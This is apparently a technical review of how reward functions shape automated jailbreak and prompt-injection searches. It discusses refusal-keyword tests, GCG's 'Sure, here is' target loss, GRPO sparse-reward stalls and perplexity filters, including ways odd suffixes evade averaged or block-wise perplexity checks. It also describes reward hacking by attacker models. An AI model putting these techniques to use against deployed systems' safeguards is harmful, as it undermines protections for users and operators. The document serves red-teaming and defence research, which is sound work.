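# Reward Design for Automated Adversarial Prompt Search: Semantic Similarity, Perplexity and Refusal Keywords

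## Automated search for adversarial prompts and the role of the reward

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a language model do something its training or rules are meant to prevent. People can write these prompts by hand or use a program to search for them. The program proposes a prompt, sends it to the model under test (the target), and scores the outcome with a number called the reward, which guides its next proposal. Because the program keeps the prompts that score well, the reward formula largely determines what kind of prompt it finds and whether the target's replies actually break a rule.

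Developers run these searches on their own models, a practice known as red teaming, to find failures before users do. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, made an early case for automating the work because hand-written tests are expensive and therefore too few and too similar. Developers now also need automation because they train models on the attacks they find, and human testers cannot write enough of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company built for this purpose and used in training GPT-5.6.

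Testing a defence with a fixed list of known attacks is a poor substitute for searching for new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested two defences that add markers or reminders to the text a model reads. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while a search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. People still did better than programs in that study. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. OpenAI's 2026 test had the opposite result, with GPT-Red succeeding in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, though the two tests used different targets and scenarios.

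### One round of the search

In a harmless example, a cooking site runs a chatbot with one rule, never to give out the house pancake recipe. The attacker, which may be a short script or another language model, proposes a prompt that asks for the recipe in some new wording. It sends the prompt to the chatbot and collects the reply. A scoring function returns a reward, perhaps 1 if the reply contains a recipe and 0 if it does not. The attacker then updates either its own parameters or its stock of prompts so that later proposals resemble the ones that scored well. This loop often repeats thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues treat a four-step loop of this sort as the common structure behind most adaptive attacks, including those by humans.

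**Gradient-guided token replacement** uses the target model's internals. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, append a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to the request and improve it one token at a time. Their loss, which is a reward with the sign reversed, falls as the target becomes more likely to open its reply with a chosen agreeing phrase. Testing every possible swap would take too much computation, so the method uses the gradient of the loss at each position to estimate roughly how far each replacement token would lower it, and shortlists the most promising ones. It then draws a random batch from the shortlist, measures the exact loss for each, and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues calculate that a 20-token string takes 256,000 queries, from 500 steps of 512 queries each. On Vicuna, an open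 model of that time, the method produced the exact target string in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for an older, nearly identical method that fixes in advance which position to change. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommended methods that work directly on text.

**Genetic search** needs no gradients. It keeps a population of prompts, breeds new ones from the best, and stops using the rest. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a version that starts from 50 prompts and uses a language model to produce offspring by rewriting one parent (mutation) or combining several (crossover). A prompt's fitness is the score a moderation classifier gives the target's reply for one category of harm. If the reply is short and matches one of 78 refusal patterns, the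 program multiplies the fitness by 0.85. The search also sorts similar prompts into species, because the population in a plain genetic search tends to fill up with variants of a few ancestors. Having more species did not reliably raise fitness or make the top prompts more varied.

**Reinforcement learning of an attacker model** updates the attacker's own weights. In an early example, Perez and colleagues trained a copy of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier estimated the probability *r* that the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the attacker received a reward of −log(1 − *r*), which rises steeply as *r* approaches 1. A penalty kept the attacker close to the model it started from, and loosening that penalty made the attacks more successful but less varied. At the loosest setting, more than 40%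 of the questions drew an offensive reply, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". *Active Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker that only maximises its reward settles on a few high-scoring prompts and doesn't explore the rest. GPT-Red trains against a changing group of defender models so that old attacks stop earning rewards. According to *AutoPI* (2026), many of the strongest recent attackers are trained with reinforcement learning, though training one often takes tens of thousands of queries.

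**A policy that picks edits** is much smaller to train than an attacker model, which has to choose every word. In *When LLM Meets DRL*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) objected that genetic methods choose their mutations at random. They trained a small network to read an encoding of the current prompt and choose one of five edits at each step: rephrase, shorten, expand, write something similar, or cross with another prompt. A helper language model carries out the edit.

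*Learning to Coordinate* (2026) adds three more families: template mutation, iterative refinement and branching search. These also need some way to tell a promising candidate from a poor one.

### Where the signal comes from

A scoring function can use three inputs: the prompt, the target's reply, and the probabilities the target assigns to tokens. The attacker always has the prompt and can run any tool on it, such as a reference language model to measure how surprising the text is (its perplexity), or an embedding model to measure how much a rewritten prompt differs in meaning from the original request. A program can check the reply for refusal phrases, pass it to a judge, or compare it with a stored answer. The attacker can use the token probabilities to compute how likely a chosen reply is, even when the target never gives it.

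An attacker's access to the target model determines which of these they can use. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to parameters and gradients, query access that also returns probabilities, and query access that returns only the generated text. Chen and colleagues assume text-only access, which rules out both the gradient method and any reward computed from the target's probabilities.

Many deployed systems put a filter in front of the model, so a prompt that the filter blocks gets no reply from the target. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) gives blocked prompts a reward of zero and gives prompts that pass the filter an intermediate score, even if the model then refuses. The attacker can then learn to pass the filter before it has obtained a forbidden answer.

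That intermediate score turns a sparse reward, which is zero except on success, into a dense one, which also grades failures. In the pancake case, if the first thousand prompts all fail, a sparse reward gives them all zero, and the attacker can't tell which came closest. A dense reward avoids this, provided that it measures closeness correctly.

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, compared dense and sparse rewards on the edit-picking search. Their dense reward was the similarity between the target's reply and a stored answer, and their sparse reward was 1 when that similarity passed 0.7 and 0 otherwise. On two small Llama models, the dense reward did slightly better (36.8% success against 32.4%, and 35.2% against 31.4%), with overlapping confidence intervals. The sparse reward did better by wider margins on Qwen3-4B (63.1%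 against 46.4%) and Tiny-aya (59.2% against 49.4%). With safety filters added around the targets, the dense reward did better in every pairing. The researchers suggest that sparse rewards fail where refusals are frequent. The filter results fit that explanation, but the Qwen result fits it less well, because the sparse reward did better there even though unmodified requests succeeded only 16.3% of the time, less often than against the larger Llama.

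### Reward, constraint, stopping rule and metric

A score can serve four purposes in such an experiment, and papers often use one score for several of them. The search tries to increase the *reward*. A *constraint* determines which candidates are allowed. A *stopping rule* determines when the search ends, and the researchers report a *metric* afterwards.

Chen and colleagues keep these mostly apart. Similarity to a stored answer is their training reward. An episode of training stops after five edits or when the reward crosses a threshold. For the final test GPT-4 judges whether the reply answers the question, a check they considered too slow to use as the reward. (GPT-4's verdict also ends the search at test time, so two of the jobs still share an instrument.)

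Constraints are harder to spot because researchers usually write them into the reward. Perez and colleagues wanted questions, so they gave any output without a question mark a reward of −3. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewards its attacker for variety only if a classifier confirms that the prompt still pursues the original request. Without that check, the attacker could get the variety bonus by changing the subject.

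The most important overlap is between the reward that guides a search and the metric used to report its success. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the judge from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, both to guide one of its searches and to report success. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, show how large the effect can be. One of their baselines trained an attacker with a moderation classifier as the reward for success. The attacker succeeded 96% of the time when scored by the same classifier, but 0% of the time when scored on whether the reply did the specific thing each test case called for. It had learned to elicit text that the classifier flags. They warn that with a shared grader, an attack can score well by exploiting weaknesses in the grader as well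 as in the target, a problem known as reward hacking. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) avoids some of this by assuming that the proper evaluators for a goal become available only after training.

### Success, fluency and stealth

An attack succeeds if a specified judge determines from the target's reply that the target did what was forbidden. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack succeeds. Fluency is how much the prompt reads like ordinary language, and it depends only on the prompt. Stealth depends on both the prompt and a particular detector, and researchers can report it as the share of successful prompts that the detector fails to flag. The same prompts can therefore have different stealth figures with different detectors.

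A prompt can be fluent, obtain the desired reply, or evade a filter without doing the other two. "Please give me your pancake recipe" is fluent, but the chatbot refuses it and a filter that looks for the word "recipe" catches it. Perez and colleagues sampled half a million fluent questions from a model with no attack training, and only 3.7% drew an offensive reply. A string of odd tokens might obtain the recipe but be unreadable and easily caught by a filter that checks for strange text. Beutel and colleagues criticize the unreadability of gradient-made suffixes, which real users are unlikely to type. A line of mistyped words can get past the "recipe" filter but only confuse the chatbot.

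If the detector only logs prompts, a flagged prompt can still succeed, so a separate stealth figure is informative. If the detector blocks flagged prompts, every counted success has already passed it, and a separate stealth figure for that detector adds no information.

### Combining the terms

A search that should find prompts with more than one of these properties needs a single number that covers them. The usual form is a weighted sum:

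*R* = success term + *a* × fluency term + *b* × similarity term

The similarity term measures how well a rewritten prompt preserves the original request. The weights *a* and *b* determine how much success the search trades for a more natural prompt or one closer to the original request. They also compensate for differences in scale, since raw perplexity can run into the thousands while a judge's probability cannot exceed 1.

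Three invented candidates for the pancake chatbot show the effect, with every term on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Success | Fluency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Natural rewording | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Original request, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When *a* and *b* are equal, the garbled prompt has the highest reward if their value is below 0.3, the natural rewording if it is between 0.3 and 2, and the original request if it is above 2. The chatbot refuses the original request every time, but it can still score highest because the reward is a sum, so perfect scores on two terms can make up for a zero on the third.

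Published rewards combine different terms. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which attacks a text classifier, uses a weighted average of the drop in the classifier's confidence and a similarity score. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds separately weighted terms for randomness and novelty, along with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. *GenBreak* (2025), which attacks image generators, subtracts the probability that a prompt is gibberish. After long training, its attacker began to misuse punctuation in ways that made its prompts look more varied, so *GenBreak* added another term to prevent this.

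Beutel and colleagues multiply their terms (success, similarity to an example attack, variety and length) so that the attacker cannot earn a high reward while neglecting any of them. In the table above, a product gives the unchanged request a reward of zero, regardless of its other scores. However, a factor close to zero also wipes out the learning signal, so they kept the length factor between 0.5 and 1. In their tests on unsafe replies, the success term was an equally weighted average of two scores, one from the moderation classifier and one for the specific request. An average, like a sum, lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on the other, and the attacker raised the moderation score but did little to raise the other.

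## Analysis of refusal-keyword and target-likelihood rewards

The cheapest reward for a search with text-only access comes from looking for refusal phrases in the target's reply. If *K* is a fixed list of phrases such as "I cannot" and *y* is the reply, the reward is

*R*(*y*) = 1 if no phrase in *K* occurs in *y*, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers usually trace the list of refusal keywords to Zou and colleagues' paper on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-guided method of token replacement. That paper sets a looser standard, under which an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the request, and judging this may require a human. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) credits the keyword test to Zou and colleagues and prints 29 phrases in an appendix. Six of the 29 are redundant because they contain a shorter phrase on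 the list ("As an AI" contains "As an").

### Errors of the keyword test

The test is right only if every reply that fails to comply contains a listed phrase and no reply that complies contains one. Neither condition holds. These are invented replies from the pancake chatbot, scored with the printed list:

| Reply | Keyword reward | Recipe given? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | No |
| "Pancakes are popular in many countries." | 1 | No |
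| "I can't share that recipe." | 1 | No |
| "I'm sorry, I shouldn't do this, but here it is: two cups of flour…" | 0 | Yes |
| "Hello! Here is the recipe: two cups of flour…" | 0 | Yes |

The third reply is a plain refusal, but the keyword check misses it because the only similar phrases on the list are "I can't provide" and "I can't assist". The last reply fails the check because "Hello!" is on the list, presumably because some model at the time opened its refusals with it.

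The request itself can also contain a word on the refusal list, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Don't Say No*. A chatbot asked for a poem about illegal parking will probably repeat the word "illegal", and the test then counts even a complete poem as a refusal.

Many implementations check only the first part of the reply for refusal keywords, and Zhou and colleagues show that no window length avoids errors. A short window of, say, 32 tokens misses refusals that come after a polite opening. A 512-token window catches them, but it also counts full answers that end with a disclaimer as refusals.

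A minimum length stops empty replies from counting as successes. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, count a reply as a success only if it has at least 10 characters and contains none of 30 phrases. Across 79 models, the success rates from this test correlated at 0.86 with those from a language-model judge. That is good enough to rank models roughly, but it is much weaker evidence that the test judges single replies correctly, which a search needs. The remark about pancakes in many countries, for example, is longer than 10 characters and still passes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found real cases of this kind, in which the target merely translated the request back into English. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes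 that refusal checks significantly overestimate attack success.

A faulty test used as a metric gives a wrong success rate, but using it as a reward also changes what the search finds. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, one gets the recipe and ten get an irrelevant reply with no refusal phrase. All eleven earn a reward of 1, so the attacker learns mainly to write more prompts like the ten worthless ones.

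### How a binary reward can stall learning

Even a perfect yes-or-no test has a second problem, which depends on how the attacker learns. Many attacker models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes several prompts for the same request, and the algorithm compares each prompt's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

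Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every prompt in the group fails, every reward equals the group mean. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes training rounds with four groups of 12 prompts each. If each prompt succeeds with probability 0.01, independently of the others, then all 12 prompts in a group fail with probability 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89. All four groups fail with probability 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62, so under a binary reward the attacker would learn nothing from more than half of the rounds. A group would need 69 prompts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

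A rare success receives a large advantage. If one prompt in a group of 12 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/12 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the successful prompt has an advantage of about 3.3 and each of the others about −0.3. For very large groups, the average size of the advantage is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. It peaks at 1 when *p* is one half, which is where *Learning on the Job* (2025) places the strongest learning signal for this kind of reward. It falls to about 0.2 at *p* = 0.01 and at *p* = 0.99, so the signal is weak both when an attacker nearly always fails and when it nearly always succeeds.

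Guo and colleagues adopted GRPO partly because rewards in this field are sparse, a problem they say it addresses effectively. GRPO does remove one difficulty, since it doesn't have to train a separate network to predict rewards. But as the calculation above shows, it cannot derive a preference from 12 rewards of zero. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise shows that most groups carry no signal early in training on a general reinforcement-learning task with sparse rewards.

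*PISmith* (2026), which attacks defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads), multiplies the advantage of successful prompts when successes are rare. This helps when a group contains at least one success, because the many failures would otherwise dominate the update, but it has no effect on a group without any, where every advantage is zero.

The other remedy is a dense reward. *Reward Integrity* uses a judge that gives partial credit for partial engagement, so that 12 failures seldom get the same score, and discards a group if its rewards hardly vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a separate score for whether the prompt is coherent and still pursues the original request. They standardise each score before adding them, because a score that varies little would otherwise have little influence on the total.

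Genetic search can stall for the same reason, because when every candidate has zero fitness, it can only choose parents at random. Replacing a strict judge with the keyword test makes nonzero rewards more common, but many of the extra passes are the errors described above.

### The target-likelihood objective

GCG avoids the stall by scoring something that varies even when every attempt fails. The attacker fixes a reply in advance and asks how probable the target model finds it. For a prompt *x* and a fixed reply made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the loss is

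*L*(*x*) = −Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | *x*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to one token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply. The sum of these terms is the negative logarithm of the whole reply's probability, so a low loss means the whole fixed reply is likely. Suppose the reply has a probability of one in a million after one prompt and one in 10,000 after another. The chatbot will refuse both prompts, so the keyword reward is 0 for both. But the loss is 13.8 for the first and 9.2 for the second (with natural logarithms), so the search can keep the second prompt.

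Zou and colleagues fixed only the opening of the reply, "Sure, here is" followed by the content of the request. They hoped that a model that begins its reply this way would go on to answer. They considered fixing a complete forbidden answer but decided against it for two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, and the target may be more likely to produce one other than the chosen one. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a single suffix that works for many.

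The fixed reply should repeat the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed by changing the subject. For example, a prompt that cancels the request and asks for a joke also makes "Sure" likely.

The objective worked well on some models from 2023. Zou and colleagues reported that using a separate suffix for each request succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

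### Two meanings of perplexity

If the target gives the four tokens of an opening probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their joint probability is the product, 0.324, and the loss is −log 0.324 ≈ 1.13. The average loss per token is 1.13/4 ≈ 0.28, and its exponential, about 1.33, is the per-token perplexity. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the target was certain to produce the opening.

This number describes the reply. Prompt perplexity is calculated the same way, but from the tokens of the prompt. A garbled suffix can have a perplexity in the thousands even when the agreeing opening it elicits has a perplexity of 1.33.

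Papers use "perplexity" for both the perplexity of a fixed reply given the prompt and the perplexity of the prompt itself, sometimes in the same paper. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha et al., 2024) defines its attack's loss as the first, but uses the second when it observes that GCG's prompts have high perplexity and that filters can therefore catch them. Minimising the first may do nothing to make the prompt more fluent.

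*Kov* (2024) has both in one formula:

loss = −log *p*(fixed reply | prompt) + λ × log-perplexity of the prompt

Here λ is the weight on fluency, and with λ at zero this is GCG's loss.

### Why a likely opening may not lead to an answer

One weakness of the loss is that it weights every token in the opening equally, although the first token largely decides whether the reply is a refusal. For example, two prompts can both have a loss of about 3.1 on a ten-token opening. With the first prompt, the chatbot gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine 0.99. With the second, it gives each of the ten about 0.735. The chatbot therefore begins to agree 5% of the time with the first prompt and more than 73% of the time with the second, where it may well go on to agree in slightly different words.

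Zhou and colleagues call this token shift, and they tested whether the loss picks out the best suffixes. They ran GCG for 500 steps and sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss. They propose giving the early tokens more weight, falling from nearly 1 at the start of the opening to 0.5 at its end. (Their printed formula multiplies each probability by its weight before taking the logarithm. That only adds a constant to the loss and could not change which prompt wins, so the weights presumably apply to the logarithms in practice.)

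The larger weakness is in what follows the opening. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that starts with it, useful or not. The chance of getting a full answer by this route is therefore

*P*(opening) × *P*(full answer | opening)

and the objective raises only the first factor. If a prompt makes the agreeing opening 90% likely but the chatbot then gives the recipe one time in ten, the chance of success is 9%. A prompt with an opening probability of only 0.324 does better if the chatbot follows through 80% of the time, which gives 26%. The search would keep the first prompt.

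*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* gives a real example with Gemma 1.1, a small open model from Google. GCG raised the probability of the agreeing opening above 60%, but the model still completed its reply harmlessly.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, measured how common this is. They ran GCG against four open models from 2023 and 2024 and sorted the replies into full answers, direct refusals, incomplete replies (the opening and then nothing, or a retraction) and unfaithful ones, which are off-topic, vague or unrealistic. A chatbot that announces the house pancake recipe and then describes pancakes made of modelling clay has given an unfaithful reply. With the usual opening and a 20-token suffix, the percentages were:

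| Target | Full answer | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |

The success rates are similar, but the models fail in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refuses outright. Gemma-2 rarely does; it usually begins its reply as the attacker wanted but then gives nothing useful. Across the four models, prompts with lower loss drew fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

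A weak search might still have caused that, so Zhu and colleagues removed the search. They wrote the agreeing opening into the model's reply themselves, which drives the loss to zero, and let the model continue. Direct refusals disappeared, but success was not significantly higher than with the attack. This is strong evidence against the objective itself, since no search could have achieved a lower loss. The researchers suspect that developers had trained newer models to recover after this particular opening, and the results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

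### Losses that push refusals down

*Don't Say No* adds a second term to the loss. Compliant answers vary enormously, while refusals are short and predictable, so Zhou and colleagues reasoned that refusals make an easier thing to aim away from. Their loss has the form

*L* = *L*(agreeing opening) + α × *L*(refusal phrases)

where the second term adds up, over each listed phrase and each position in the reply, a penalty on the probability *q* of the phrase's tokens.

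Zhou and colleagues use the penalty −log(1 − *q*), known as an unlikelihood loss. It falls from 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 to 0.01 at *q* = 0.01 and levels off at zero, so making an already improbable phrase less probable barely reduces the loss. The more obvious penalty, log *q*, is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. It falls towards minus infinity as *q* approaches zero, so the search could keep lowering the total by making an improbable phrase even less probable while neglecting the opening.

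In their tests, the combined loss clearly beat GCG's on Llama-2, whether they scored the replies by refusal keywords or with the HarmBench judge. The HarmBench result is more persuasive, because a loss that suppresses listed phrases will do well on a test for those phrases. On Vicuna and Mistral, which were easy targets, both losses came close to 100% success.

The added term is in effect a graded version of the keyword reward and, like it, fails to detect replies that neither refuse nor answer. The *AdvPrefix* figures suggest that, on a model like Gemma-2, turning every direct refusal into a full answer would raise success only from 11% to 15%. The penalty also covers later positions, so it might prevent some retractions, but even if it made every incomplete reply complete, the 68% of replies that were unfaithful would remain.

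### Choosing better openings

Zhu and colleagues kept the target-likelihood objective but changed the opening. They chose an opening for each target model and request using two criteria, which correspond to the two factors in the product above. First, the model should usually give a full answer once its reply starts with the opening. They estimated this by writing candidate openings into the model's reply and having a judge score the continuations. Second, the opening should already be fairly likely before the search begins, so that the search has to raise its probability less. The criteria tend to conflict because a longer opening makes a full answer more likely but is harder to elicit, so they combined the two in a weighted sum.

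A variant accepts any of several openings and maximises the sum of their probabilities:

*L*(*x*) = −log Σ *p*(opening | *x*)

A model that always starts with one acceptable opening then scores as well as a model that alternates between two.

With a single selected opening and the same 20-token suffix, full answers rose from 13% to 24% on Llama-2, from 13% to 55% on Llama-3, from 17% to 45% on Llama-3.1 and from 11% to 42% on Gemma-2. But some failures became more common. On Gemma-2, unfaithful replies fell by half but direct refusals rose from 4% to 17%, and on Llama-3.1, unfaithful replies rose from 18% to 33%. Using several openings helped on some models and made little difference on others.

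A better test of an objective is whether a stronger search raises the success rate. Zhu and colleagues doubled the suffix to 40 tokens, which lowered the loss for both kinds of opening. With the usual opening, success went from 11% to 10% on Gemma-2 and stayed at about 17% on Llama-3.1. With the selected openings, it rose by roughly nine percentage points on both models. On Llama-2, however, success with the usual opening also rose, from 13% to 26%. This fits the earlier pattern that attacks on Llama-2 failed mostly through direct refusal, which a lower loss does reduce.

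The same judge chose the openings and scored the results, which could have inflated the gains. In a version of the experiment that optimised the whole prompt, the gains were also large under three other judges on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-2, but smaller on Llama-3.1, at 6 to 21 points. Zhu and colleagues say that none of the replies contained materially harmful information beyond what is already on the internet. Selecting the openings also requires sampling many replies for each request.

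*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* goes further and drops the single fixed reply. It instead maximizes the average score a judge gives the target's replies, estimated from a few samples. This change roughly doubled GCG's success on Llama-2 and Llama-3. The older objective is a special case in which the only sample is the agreeing opening and its reward is always 1. But sampling makes successes sparse again, because a well-defended model produces almost no harmful replies at the start of an attack. The researchers therefore add a ready-made reply to the samples, which can be the agreeing opening.

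## Analysis of perplexity as a measure of prompt fluency

Refusal keywords and target likelihood both score the target's reply, whereas prompt perplexity scores the prompt. For a prompt *x* made of tokens *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the perplexity under a reference language model is

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁))

Each −log *p* is a token's surprise, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, so perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

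### What the number depends on

A prompt's perplexity depends on the reference model used to compute it. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attackers typically use the target model as the reference, while defenders more often use one separate model for all prompts. An attacker may therefore lower a prompt's perplexity under one model while the filter checks it under another. The choice of model also affects how well perplexity works as a measure. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, did worse on multilingual text with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data.

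Two equally good models can give the same text different perplexities because they split it into tokens differently. Suppose both assign a sentence the same probability, with a total surprisal of 30 nats. If one model splits it into 10 tokens, the perplexity is *e*³ ≈ 20. If the other splits it into 20, the perplexity is *e*^1.5 ≈ 4.5. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, and found that perplexity mostly tracked vocabulary size. Models with small vocabularies split text into more tokens and so had lower perplexities, whatever the language. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) describes the usual remedy of dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. This works within one language but not between languages, since some scripts need three bytes for a character where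 English needs one.

Tokenization can also make text in an unfamiliar script look more fluent than it is. A tokenizer built for one script splits another into single bytes, and the larger number of tokens lowers the average loss per token, and therefore the perplexity. A perplexity threshold set on English prompts therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of fluency in other languages.

Perplexity also depends on length, because the first few tokens have little context to make them predictable. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, that repeated passages lower it, and that punctuation alone can change it a lot. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives examples scored with a much newer model, OLMo2-13B. A repetitive text and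 a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

### Averages and windows

Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, so ordinary text can hide a short stretch of odd text. Fifty fluent tokens with a mean surprise of 3 nats have a perplexity of about 20, while twenty odd tokens with a mean of 9 nats have a perplexity of about 8,100. If the odd tokens follow the fluent ones and stay equally surprising, the combined prompt averages (50 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 70 ≈ 4.71 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 111. With 500 fluent tokens instead of 50, the perplexity would be about 25.

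Detectors can avoid this by computing perplexity over short windows and taking the highest value. With a window of *W* tokens,

MaxPPL(*x*) = max over *t* of exp(−(1/*W*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)), summed from *i* = *t* to *t* + *W* − 1

With *W* = 10, the maximum window perplexity in the example is about 8,100, however much fluent text comes first. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) moves the window one token at a time, whereas *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* cuts the prompt into separate blocks. If a block boundary splits ten odd tokens evenly, each block averages 6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 400, while the sliding-window maximum is still about 8,100.

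A windowed maximum reacts to any local surprise, even a harmless one. Suppose a rare surname has a surprisal of 12 nats in a sentence whose other tokens have 3 nats each. A two-token window that contains the surname has a perplexity of about 1,800, and a ten-token window about 49. Longer windows reduce the effect of a single surname, but not of longer stretches of unusual text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms.

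### Four ways to bring fluency into a search

Suppose the pancake chatbot gives out its recipe 90% of the time for a garbled prompt with a mean surprise of 6 nats per token, and 60% of the time for a natural prompt with a mean of 3 nats. Both prompts are 20 tokens long. Which one a search selects depends on how it accounts for fluency.

The simplest way to include perplexity in the reward is a weighted penalty, which lets the search trade fluency for success, like the weighted sums described earlier. If the reward is the success rate minus *w* times the mean surprise, the garbled prompt gets the higher reward when *w* is below 0.1, and the natural one does when *w* is above 0.1.

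In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a loss much like the one in *Kov*, with weights of α on perplexity and 1 − α on the agreeing opening. As α rose, the success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with no attack. At α = 0.1, nearly all the prompts had an average perplexity low enough to pass a filter, but only 20% passed when the filter used ten-token windows. At that weight, the attack was about as effective as no attack. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of optimising text token by token, so the result shows a conflict between low perplexity and attack success for that search method, but not necessarily for others.

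A perplexity penalty can also lower perplexity without making prompts fluent. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) penalised perplexity measured with the target model. Their search found low-perplexity prompts that people would call nonsense, including some that repeated single tokens dozens of times. One such prompt had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B. This is reward hacking, and it exploits the low perplexity of repetitive text, which Wang and colleagues had described two years earlier.

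Thompson and Sklar changed the perplexity penalty to an average over several reference models, since a string of nonsense is less likely to have low perplexity under two or three models at once. They also added a repetition penalty in which a token that occurs *c* times contributes (*c* − 1)^1.5. They set its weight so that repeating a token for the first time raises the reward only if it lowers the prompt's total surprisal by more than 1.8 nats. They concede that the repetition penalty is crude because it also penalizes words like "the".

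A hard threshold removes the trade. With a limit of 4 nats, the garbled prompt in the example gets a reward of zero, and no success rate could make up for that. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, apply the limit to the *k* least likely tokens in the prompt:

*R*′(*x*) = *R*(*x*) if the mean log-probability of those *k* tokens is at least *T*, and 0 otherwise

Fluent text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute this figure, so it resembles a windowed maximum, except that the tokens need not be adjacent. Kwon and colleagues needed the limit because their toxicity classifier tended to score gibberish at 0.2 to 0.3, and attackers settled for those scores. The limit has the usual drawback of a sparse signal, since a prompt that just misses it gets the same zero as complete gibberish, and a prompt that passes gains nothing from becoming more fluent.

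Another approach is to sample candidates from a language model, so that the search considers only low-perplexity prompts. If every sampled token must have a probability of at least 0.01, no token has a negative log-probability above 4.6 nats, and neither the whole prompt nor any window in it can have a perplexity above 100. The search then picks the most successful candidate, so if only high-perplexity prompts work, it returns a low-perplexity prompt that fails. The beam search of Sadasivan and colleagues draws its candidates this way. Thompson and Sklar borrowed its method of proposing tokens but still got the repetition and nonsense described above, because likely tokens do not always form readable text.

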